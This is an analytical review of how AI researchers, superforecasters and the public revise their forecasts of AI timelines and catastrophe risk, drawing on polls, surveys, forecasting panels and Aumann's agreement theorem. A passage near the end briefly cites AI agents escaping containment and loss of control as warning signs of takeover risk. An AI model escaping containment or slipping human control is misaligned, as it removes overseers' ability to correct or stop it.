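There was no control group, but the whole event took about an hour, so outside news is unlikely to explain the change. If people had been changing their answers at random, about as many should have gone down as up. Pressure to agree with the speaker is a more serious concern, even with anonymous answers, because the audience had just listened to Soares and he was also one of the people running the poll. A control group that heard an equally good speaker argue against AI risk would have helped separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the speaker.

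The audience also became more confident. The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%, with the largest average increase among people who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It probably does suggest that the change was sincere but, as in the Zürich experiment, greater confidence doesn't have to mean greater accuracy.

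Kestin and Soares report no later poll, so we don't know how long the newcomers' 12-point rise lasted. This means their result can't be compared directly with Gates's follow-up, which measured lasting effects on researchers but not how much, if at all, their probability estimates changed.

### A debate that moved its audience the other way

On 22 June 2023, an audience in Toronto heard a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them.

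The audience voted before and after the debate. Two-thirds initially sided with Bengio and Tegmark that AI was a threat, but the technology blog Global Nerdy reported that LeCun and Mitchell won the debate by gaining 4% of the vote. LeCun and Mitchell had more people to win over because most of the audience started on the other side.

The Harvard audience heard one advocate and a moderator, while the Toronto audience heard two committed advocates on each side. That may be why one audience became more worried and the other slightly less, but the events also differed in their speakers, questions and dates. A yes-or-no vote is also a crude measure. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably vote either way, and could switch sides without changing that estimate if they decided that 5% isn't a "threat".

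## Have events moved estimates more than arguments have?

AI researchers' timelines shortened by 13 years between two surveys that involved no debate. In the AI Impacts survey from the summer of 2022, the combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. In October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date was 2047. Grace and colleagues report that it had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

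The same researchers' estimates of risk barely rose, and on one question they fell.

| Forecast | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, median | 5% | 5% |
| The same question, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome through inability to control AI, median | 10% | 10% |
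| Extremely bad long-run outcome, mean | 14% | 9% |

Disagreement about extinction didn't shrink either. The middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points in both years on the undated question, and 29 points in both years on the question about inability to control AI. According to AI Impacts, the median for an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016, and it was still 5% seven years later despite the events in between.

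### Two waves, mostly different people

These figures can't show how many researchers changed their minds. The 2022 and 2023 waves were separate samples, and a change in who answers can shift a combined forecast even if nobody revises their own.

Between the waves, the sample grew from 738 respondents to 2,778, and the AI Impacts team invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues found that the wider pool made little difference to opinion. They also found that respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. A change in where respondents studied can't plausibly explain the 13-year drop, because even going from a sample with no such respondents to one made up entirely of them would shift the estimate by only about 11 years. Most of the drop probably reflects a real change of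 opinion among researchers, though nobody can say whether many changed their estimates a little or a few changed them a lot.

An earlier study that followed the same people over time found no such drop. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) resurveyed researchers in late 2019 who had answered the 2016 survey. Their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. AI Impacts also warns, in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), that the follow-up reworded many questions and changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence. The follow-up took place three years before ChatGPT came out, so it can't show how those researchers reacted to it.

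### A panel that answers the same question twice

FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to follow individuals over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy et al., 2025) describes monthly surveys on AI's future capabilities, adoption and effects. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. They give forecasts and written reasons but don't debate each other.

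In the first wave, between June and August 2025, panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; Level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and Level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Each panelist assigned the levels probabilities totaling 100%, from which an expected level can be calculated. The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times.

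| Expected level of AI's impact by 2040 | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

An expert who moved ten percentage points of probability from Level 7 to Level 9 would raise their expected level by 0.20, so the average expert's change was modest. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that. But one level is a wide margin on this scale, since it separates electricity from agriculture. The 74% would include someone who rose by half a level.

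Large rises were only four percentage points more common than large falls. If the two were of similar size, they nearly cancelled out, and most of the average increase must have come from people who moved by less than a level. The answers about the single most likely level fit this. The share of matched experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

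The gap between the two groups also narrowed, from 0.36 levels to 0.17, mainly because superforecasters moved towards the experts. In the 2022 tournament, four months of argument and prizes for persuasion had produced little convergence on AI risk. The two results are only loosely comparable, because LEAP's question was about AI's importance, and a technology can be as important as electricity without causing deaths.

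The panel results also cannot show that events alone caused the rise. FRI publishes the results of each wave, so panelists could have looked up other people's forecasts before answering again, and they could have read arguments elsewhere. They also had nine more months to think. Still, FRI was not trying to persuade them, and AI systems improved quickly during those months, so news of that progress is the most likely cause.

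### When the panel expects AGI

The 2026 wave also included a new question about AGI, defined as a commercial AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of each occupation's economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of LEAP's members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and then gave a year assuming this happens.

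The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates leave out the futures in which the panel never agrees that AGI has arrived. For someone who holds the median expert's views, the overall chance by 2050 is

0.8 × 50% = 40%.

The experts' median 75% date was 2065, which makes the overall chance of AGI by then 60%. The overall chance would therefore reach 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065, so quoting 2050 as the experts' 50% date makes their forecast seem slightly earlier than it is.

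Superforecasters expected nearer milestones at least as soon as experts did. The evaluation group METR measures AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured in hours of human expert work. The median superforecaster expected a model to reach eight hours with 80% success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups expected a horizon of about three and a half hours at that success rate at the end of 2026. METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

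### Catastrophe in fast and slow futures

LEAP's next wave, in May and June 2026, was about harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. As in the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

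| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's summary doesn't include matching medians for superforecasters. It does include both groups' estimates for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the chance at 70%, experts at 62%, and the public at 35%. Superforecasters and experts both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035.

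The table's estimates are not directly comparable with the tournament's final medians for catastrophe by 2100, which were 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. Both use the same threshold, but the tournament's question made no assumption about the pace of progress. If a panelist gives 2% in the slow future, 10% in the rapid one and something in between for moderate progress, their overall estimate could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, depending on how likely they think each future is. That range runs from close to the superforecasters' median to close to the AI experts' median.

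The participants differed too. Many of the tournament's AI experts specialised in the dangers of AI, whereas LEAP's expert group also includes people from economics, industry and policy. Tournament participants had also spent months discussing their answers. A lower figure from LEAP could mean that experts had become less worried, or only that the institute had asked experts who were less worried to begin with.

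### Forecasting what the panel will say

Another LEAP question, which drew criticism, used the slow and rapid scenarios along with a moderate one. LEAP asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the progress that had occurred. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which FRI first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

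Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Two panelists could likewise both answer 23% and hold very different beliefs:

- One thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will.
- The other is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to misjudge it and choose "rapid".

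The first gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and the second gives it none. One of the report's authors, replying personally, defended the format as intersubjective scoring. FRI nevertheless changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario (recorded in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*).

Another complaint was that the slow scenario already included considerable progress, such as AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, so panelists who expected less had no lower option. The same author replied that these panelists could still choose the slow scenario as the "best match", and agreed that the institute should use that phrase when reporting results.

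The first objection applies less to the AGI question, because it asks for a real probability that most panelists will agree that AI has met the definition. But it is still a forecast of opinion. If AI met every part of the definition in 2040 and most panelists took five years to accept it, the correct answer would be 2045. The correction doesn't affect the matched result on AI's impact, because that result doesn't involve the vote-share question.

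### Scoring the 2022 forecasts

Events can also show who was right. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved, including four on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
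| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and superforecasters were further off on all four questions. Yet the groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, partly because the domain experts expected too much change on others. The experts predicted that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts also made the larger error on the price of hydrogen produced with renewable electricity.

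Someone who simply expected technology to change quickly would have scored well on the AI questions and badly on the climate ones. The four AI results are therefore fairly weak evidence that the experts had special insight into AI, especially since all four stem from one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. Neither group's members typically beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue.

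The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between the two. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold a distinctive view of AI risk. This may be because forecasting benchmarks and forecasting extinction take different skills. The test also had little chance of finding a connection, because the participant groups differed so little in accuracy.

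The forecasts scored so far give superforecasters a good reason to reconsider their timelines but no comparable reason to reconsider their risk estimates. Someone who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 has learned that AI is progressing faster than they expected, but not what a very capable AI would do.

### Benjamin Todd's scoring

More recent forecasts also proved too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own as a LEAP panelist. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

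In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panelists forecast lower scores, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also forecast a score of 23% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before then.

Todd gives two reasons for these errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that when a benchmark score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it instead of adding a fixed number of points. A forecaster who has seen a score go from 2% to 4% might add two points per period and expect 10% three periods later, but if the score keeps doubling, it will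 be 32%. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

No one had to persuade him, because he had written down numbers that could be proved wrong within months, and the misses revealed particular errors in his method. Estimates of extinction by 2100 never get this kind of feedback.

The largest misses were in mathematics. Todd cites the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The 2023 survey had put this milestone 27 years away, in about 2050, so there is no sign that another year of progress shortened the timeline. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the Millennium list. Todd had given only a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

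In 2025, LEAP panelists were deeply divided over whether AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance and another quarter gave at most 30%. If the question resolves as a yes, the Brier penalty will be 0.036 for a forecast of 81% and 0.49 for one of 30%. If the more sceptical quarter learn from such a result, experts' timelines should converge in later waves.

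Todd's scoring has weaknesses. He chose which forecasts to examine, some were informal, and several measured the same trend. He also mentions that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Someone could accept every benchmark result and still expect society to change slowly, as many of the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration did.

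### The AI Futures Project's revisions

A few forecasters publish both their changes and the reasons for them, including members of the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. The group's main milestone is the Automated Coder, AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The table shows the dates by which two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, thought there was a 50% chance of reaching this milestone.

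| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | More than 2 years |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | About 2 years |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | About 2 years |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) credit most of the April revision to new measurements. METR had updated its benchmark, and new models continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

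A rough calculation shows how much each change matters. Assume a starting horizon of 1.5 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours. Three years of work is then 12 doublings away, and one year is about 10.4:

12 × 5.5 months = 66 months

10.4 × 4 months ≈ 42 months.

The two changes together move the forecast about two years earlier. Shortening the doubling time alone would move it 18 months earlier, so most of the revision comes from the measured trend and the rest from Kokotajlo's impression of a single AI model. The group's full forecasting model is more complicated and gives earlier dates.

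In August the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up programming. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the speed-up beyond normal speed grows exponentially. Kokotajlo thought programmers with AI were working at twice their normal speed, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The new method mostly agreed with the old one, so the group's forecasts changed only slightly, but its members became somewhat more confident in them.

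Other people's opinions had some influence too. In April the group gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies, who still expected automation even sooner. In August, Kokotajlo thought survey data suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, but he chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher who thought growth was slower.

Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, use the same model and read the same evidence. That evidence moved their forecasts in the same direction but left them about as far apart as when they started. Events can shift everyone's forecasts without bringing them closer together if people differ in something that the events don't test. Lifland, for example, gives a 10% chance that the Automated Coder won't arrive until after October 2070, whereas Kokotajlo's equivalent date is April 2030.

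### Closer on timelines, unclear on risk

Superforecasters used to expect much slower AI progress than AI experts did, but that difference seems to have largely disappeared. In 2022 the median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060, while the median AI expert expected it in 2046. By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters had a slightly earlier median date for AGI than the experts did. The two comparisons use different definitions and different people, and only nine AI experts answered the 2022 question, so the exact size of the change means little. But later evidence also suggests that the difference shrank, since the groups gave similar forecasts for METR's time horizons and the matched panelists converged on AI's overall importance.

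Scoring may have contributed, but its effect can't be separated from that of the events it measured. Even without FRI's analysis, superforecasters could have learned in July 2025 that AI had performed at gold-medal level in the Olympiad. To isolate the effect of scoring, FRI could send a random half of the panel their own scores before the next wave and compare their revisions with those of the other half.

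There is less evidence about risk. The AI Impacts median risk estimates did not change while timelines shortened by 13 years, which suggests that researchers don't automatically treat earlier AI as more dangerous. FRI has published no new superforecaster median to replace the 0.38% for extinction by 2100, so the evidence doesn't establish that the two groups have failed to converge. Their similar answers about a disaster with 50 deaths don't establish that they have converged, because they disagreed mainly about much larger disasters.

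Simple arithmetic gives one reason to expect little movement. In 2022 superforecasters already gave a 74.8% chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2100. Suppose that AI can cause extinction only if AGI arrives, and that someone who holds the superforecasters' median views becomes certain that it will. Their estimate of extinction would rise to

0.38% / 0.748 ≈ 0.51%.

This is still far below the AI experts' 3%. The calculation assumes that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it comes, but LEAP's experts estimate that a catastrophe this century is five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

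Some researchers have since said that events changed their view of the danger itself. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago he and many other computer scientists would have dismissed the idea of an AI takeover until they saw warning signs, such as AI agents escaping containment or solving Millennium Prize problems. He thinks those signs have now appeared, and criticises people who respond to each one by asking for another. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon. People who speak out are not a random sample of experts, but both statements date from September 2026, three months after LEAP's survey on catastrophe closed.

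If the panel answers the same questions again, its members' new answers can be checked against their earlier ones. An expert who gave 2% for a slow future and 10% for a rapid one should now give a higher overall estimate if they have come to think the rapid one is more likely.

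## Why do informed people hear each other out and still disagree?

AI experts and superforecasters have moved closer on timelines, but there is no clear sign that they have on the risk of catastrophe. Two people can listen carefully to each other, accept all the same evidence, and still disagree widely if they began with different estimates. Robert Aumann, a mathematician and economist, proved that two rational people who start with the same prior probabilities must agree if their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

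### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must give an event the same probability if they meet three conditions:

- They have the same priors, which are the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence.
- They revise those priors by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.
- Their current estimates are common knowledge, so both know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

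They can have seen quite different evidence, and they don't have to share it. In one of Aumann's examples, two people know nothing about how a coin is weighted, and each sees a single toss. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

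If they had each seen four tosses, with three heads for one person and one for the other, they would also have said 2/3 and 1/3. But if neither knows how many tosses the other saw, neither can tell how much weight to give the other's estimate, and they may need several rounds of revised estimates before they agree.

Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as another of Aumann's examples shows when retold as a raffle. Someone draws one of four tickets, and numbers 1 and 4 win. Ann learns only whether the number is in the lower or upper half, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. If the ticket is number 1, Ann puts the chance of a win at 1/2 and Bob puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, but Bob can't be sure that Ann knows his, because the ticket might be number 3, which Ann couldn't tell from number 4. If Bob and then Ann say their estimates aloud, Bob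 can rule out number 3, because with that ticket she would have said 0, and he moves to 1/2 too.

Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration spent eight weeks discussing their forecasts with each other, which brought them fairly close to common knowledge, but the other two conditions were not met. Rosenberg and colleagues think the skeptic and concerned groups started with different priors, and some participants gave probabilities that broke the rules of arithmetic. Many also doubted that the other side reasoned well, so they had little reason to take its estimates as a sign of good evidence.

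Philosophers have found further gaps between Aumann's theorem and real disputes. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identified four assumptions that the theorem relies on but doesn't state, including common knowledge that both people share a prior and that each updates correctly. Weakening any one of them can allow disagreement to persist. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the assumption of identical priors problematic and note that disagreements often persist after people have been thoroughly briefed and had a chance to deliberate.

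Aumann wrote that bringing estimates together, as the Delphi method does, makes sense if people are indirectly exchanging information, but not if their priors differed from the outset. A Delphi panel on AI risk can therefore pool what its members know, but more rounds won't help them decide which prior to start from.

### The same evidence from two starting points

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

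new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence.

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely it would be if a catastrophe were coming than if it weren't. Suppose a skeptic who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned person who puts it at 25% both accept that a new finding has a strength of three.

Skeptic: 1/999 × 3 = 3/999, which is a probability of about 0.3%

Concerned person: 1/3 × 3 = 1, which is a probability of 50%.

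Both people have listened, agreed about the evidence and updated correctly, yet the gap between their estimates has doubled from about 25 percentage points to about 50. The table shows how other shared evidence would affect the same two people's estimates.

| Strength of shared evidence | Skeptic | Concerned person | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 50% | 49.7 |
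| 1/3 (reassuring) | 0.03% | 10% | 10.0 |
| 333 | 25% | 99.1% | 74.1 |

Raising the skeptic to 25% would take evidence with a strength of 333, equivalent to between five and six independent findings as strong as the first. The same evidence would make the concerned person almost certain of catastrophe. The concerned person's odds stay 333 times the skeptic's throughout, because the evidence multiplies both by the same number.

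Karger and colleagues thought the lack of movement in the 2022 tournament would be puzzling if participants had been careful Bayesians, but it would be puzzling only if they had also shared a prior. Two Bayesians with different priors who exchange a few arguments of modest strength should finish about as far apart as they started.

In practice people also disagree about how strong the evidence is. One question in the 2023 collaboration was whether an AI robot would be able to assemble a complicated model car by 2030. A skeptic with the alias Flint gave this a 75% chance, but would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1.1% whether or not it happened. Yael, from the concerned group, gave it a 33% chance, but would raise the risk estimate from 17.5% to 21% if it happened.

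### Slow change or a more capable species

The two groups based their priors on different parts of history. Skeptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes. New technology takes a long time to spread, and some earlier alarms, such as the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000, led to little harm. The concerned group tended to start from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives. As humans spread, large mammals died out on most continents.

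Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would keep surviving alongside something smarter than themselves.

The choice of comparison also affects which outcome seems to need a long explanation. Teshi, a concerned participant, observed that skeptics ask what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people ask what would have to go right for it to survive. This can matter enormously even when both sides are equally unsure about every step. If five things must all happen and each has a 50% chance given the ones before, the probability is

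0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

Suppose two people agree that each of five independent safeguards has a 50% chance of failing. If one thinks extinction requires all five to fail, they will put its probability at about 3%. The other will put it at about 97% if they think a single failure is enough.

Some evidence suggests that these comparisons influence people's estimates. In the final survey, three skeptics named the long chain of steps as their main disagreement with the other group. One concerned participant lowered an estimate after reconsidering how other human species fared once modern humans appeared. But Rosenberg and colleagues base their account on what people said while defending estimates they already held, and some may have settled on a number before choosing a piece of history to match it.

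### Trust in long arguments

Skeptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Blake, a skeptic, told an opponent on a call that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". Stella, from the concerned group, summarised the skeptics as saying that arguments have often turned out to be wrong when they run through several steps without direct evidence and depend on vague concepts such as intelligence. Wesley, also from the concerned group, said that past cases were less useful for AI than for most forecasts, so he relied more on arguments about AI itself.

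This difference fits the cruxes each group preferred, real-world harm for the skeptics and a theoretical solution to alignment for the concerned group.

It can't be the whole explanation, though. The superforecasters who reviewed Joseph Carlsmith's six-step argument disagreed with him mainly about its last two steps, so they objected to particular claims rather than to theoretical reasoning in general. Nobody has shown which habit produces better forecasts of unprecedented events. Rosenberg and colleagues list that as a question for future research, along with whether the same people would split the same way in debates about other subjects.

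### Causes, forecasts and values

People might also disagree about AI risk because they care about different things. If so, more evidence would do little to bring them together. In *Why They Disagree* (first posted December 2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for signs of this in public arguments.

The study used the first 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews, many with scientists and technology executives. Two language models independently broke each guest's arguments about AI into premises, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They also added premises that the argument needed but the speaker had left unsaid.

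The team then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. The models judged that the conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, and looked for the premises on which the two arguments differed. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were resolved.

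| Type of premise | Average share of all premises | Average share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Causes and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements, and values for only a ninth. The two columns would match if every type of premise were equally contentious.

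The disagreement between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled indefinitely, is typical. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and good systems to help contain the damage from bad ones. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves, and thinks an existential disaster would leave no second chance.

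Koçak and colleagues also found that pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47, so anyone who distrusts long arguments has nearly as much reason to distrust the optimists' arguments.

The method's main weakness is that people often don't state their values. The models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises, and if they missed others, the study would understate moral disagreement. Koçak and colleagues reply that values played a larger role when they applied the same method to arguments about AI companions, where speakers disagreed about whether an artificial relationship can be as good as a human one. Values made up 33.4% of all disagreements in that debate, compared with 25.6% of premises. But the debate was small, and the difference was not statistically significant.

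The speakers were also all guests on one programme, and most of those paired weren't answering each other. In a real exchange, they might have resolved some disagreements and discovered new ones. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. That is reassuring about the extraction, but it takes more judgement to decide where two arguments conflict and which conflict is at the root of the disagreement.

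Koçak and colleagues cite the 2023 collaboration as independent support for their view that moral conflict isn't the main cause of the disagreement. That support is weaker than they suggest, because the collaboration's organisers didn't set out to compare the participants' moral values. The organisers found that the groups trusted different kinds of evidence. This is compatible with the podcast study, which identifies the premises people disagree about but can't explain why people accept or reject them.

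Values clearly matter for some questions about AI. When Saeri and colleagues asked their Delphi panel who was responsible for the risks of many AI systems interacting, panelists disagreed partly over whether companies that supply computing infrastructure should answer for harms several steps removed from them, which more data wouldn't settle. The probability of extinction is a factual question, although people's values can affect which futures they count as a catastrophe.

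### Whose change of mind would count?

The collaboration's participants were more willing to learn from some people than others. For skeptics, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether the 2022 tournament's median superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 would rise from about 0.4% to at least 5%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimated probability of existential catastrophe had halved.

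The table shows how informative the median member of each group expected the answers to be, as a share of the maximum possible for any question.

| People who might change their minds | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers | 0% | 2.43% |

The questions that Rosenberg and colleagues call highly informative are so only compared with the other questions. Even from the question that ranked highest for their group, the median concerned participant would learn less than a fortieth of what they would learn from finding out whether the catastrophe will happen.

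Seven of the nine skeptics who considered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't change their estimate at all. Gus, a skeptic, said that those researchers seemed to think very differently from him, and that he would want to know why they had changed their minds. Because only the other group would react, the question was expected to increase the typical pair's disagreement by about 10% on the project's measure.

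Social pressure is one possible explanation for the result. People may adopt the opinions of friends and colleagues because disagreeing is uncomfortable or would hurt them. A superforecaster who became alarmed about AI before the others did might lose standing among them, and an alignment researcher who stopped worrying might lose a sense of shared purpose. If so, each group's views could stay the same because every member is waiting for the others to change their minds first.

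The other reading is that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as information. If several careful researchers have halved their estimates by 2030, they have probably seen something important, and someone who trusts their judgement should expect to find it convincing too. Rosenberg and colleagues think this reading is more likely, and the question's wording supports it, because participants had to say what they would believe in a future where the shift had happened. Most seem to have asked themselves what else would be true in that future.

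The size of the concerned group's reaction also gives this reading some support. Its median member would go from 25% to 6% if the researchers halved their estimates, while someone just copying the researchers would go to about 12.5%. Falling to 6% is how a person would respond to reassuring evidence that cut the odds by a factor of about five, as if participants imagined a major discovery behind the shift. But they may only have been imagining that the researchers cut their estimates by much more than half.

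No one has directly tested either reading. Organisers could ask participants what they would think if trusted colleagues changed their minds and published all their reasons, but the reasons seemed weak. People who want information should then move much less, while those who feel social pressure should still want to follow. This wouldn't completely separate the two readings, because it can be sensible to trust a good forecaster's judgement even when the forecaster can't fully explain it.

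Whichever reading is right, selective trust helps disagreement last. Each group can dismiss the other's estimates as poorly reasoned. Exchanging estimates then has almost no effect, even though it led Aumann's two coin-watchers to agree.

### Settled views and motivated reasoning

The collaboration's organisers picked people who were likely to keep disagreeing. If months of argument in the 2022 tournament had moved someone's estimate well above 1%, that person was ineligible for the skeptic group. The organisers chose the concerned participants partly for their ability to present the case for concern, which favours people who have already thought through the usual objections.

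People with less settled views seem easier to persuade, as Vael Gates's interviews and the Harvard talk suggested. But the organisers of the 2022 tournament didn't select people for disagreeing about AI, and those participants hardly converged either. Selecting people who disagreed probably explains part of the collaboration's result, but much less of the tournament's.

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it supports what one wants to believe. Aumann mentions the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or conflicts with their existing ideas. This could affect either side of the AI debate, because some concerned participants had built careers on the danger and superforecasters have a reputation for not being carried away by dramatic predictions.

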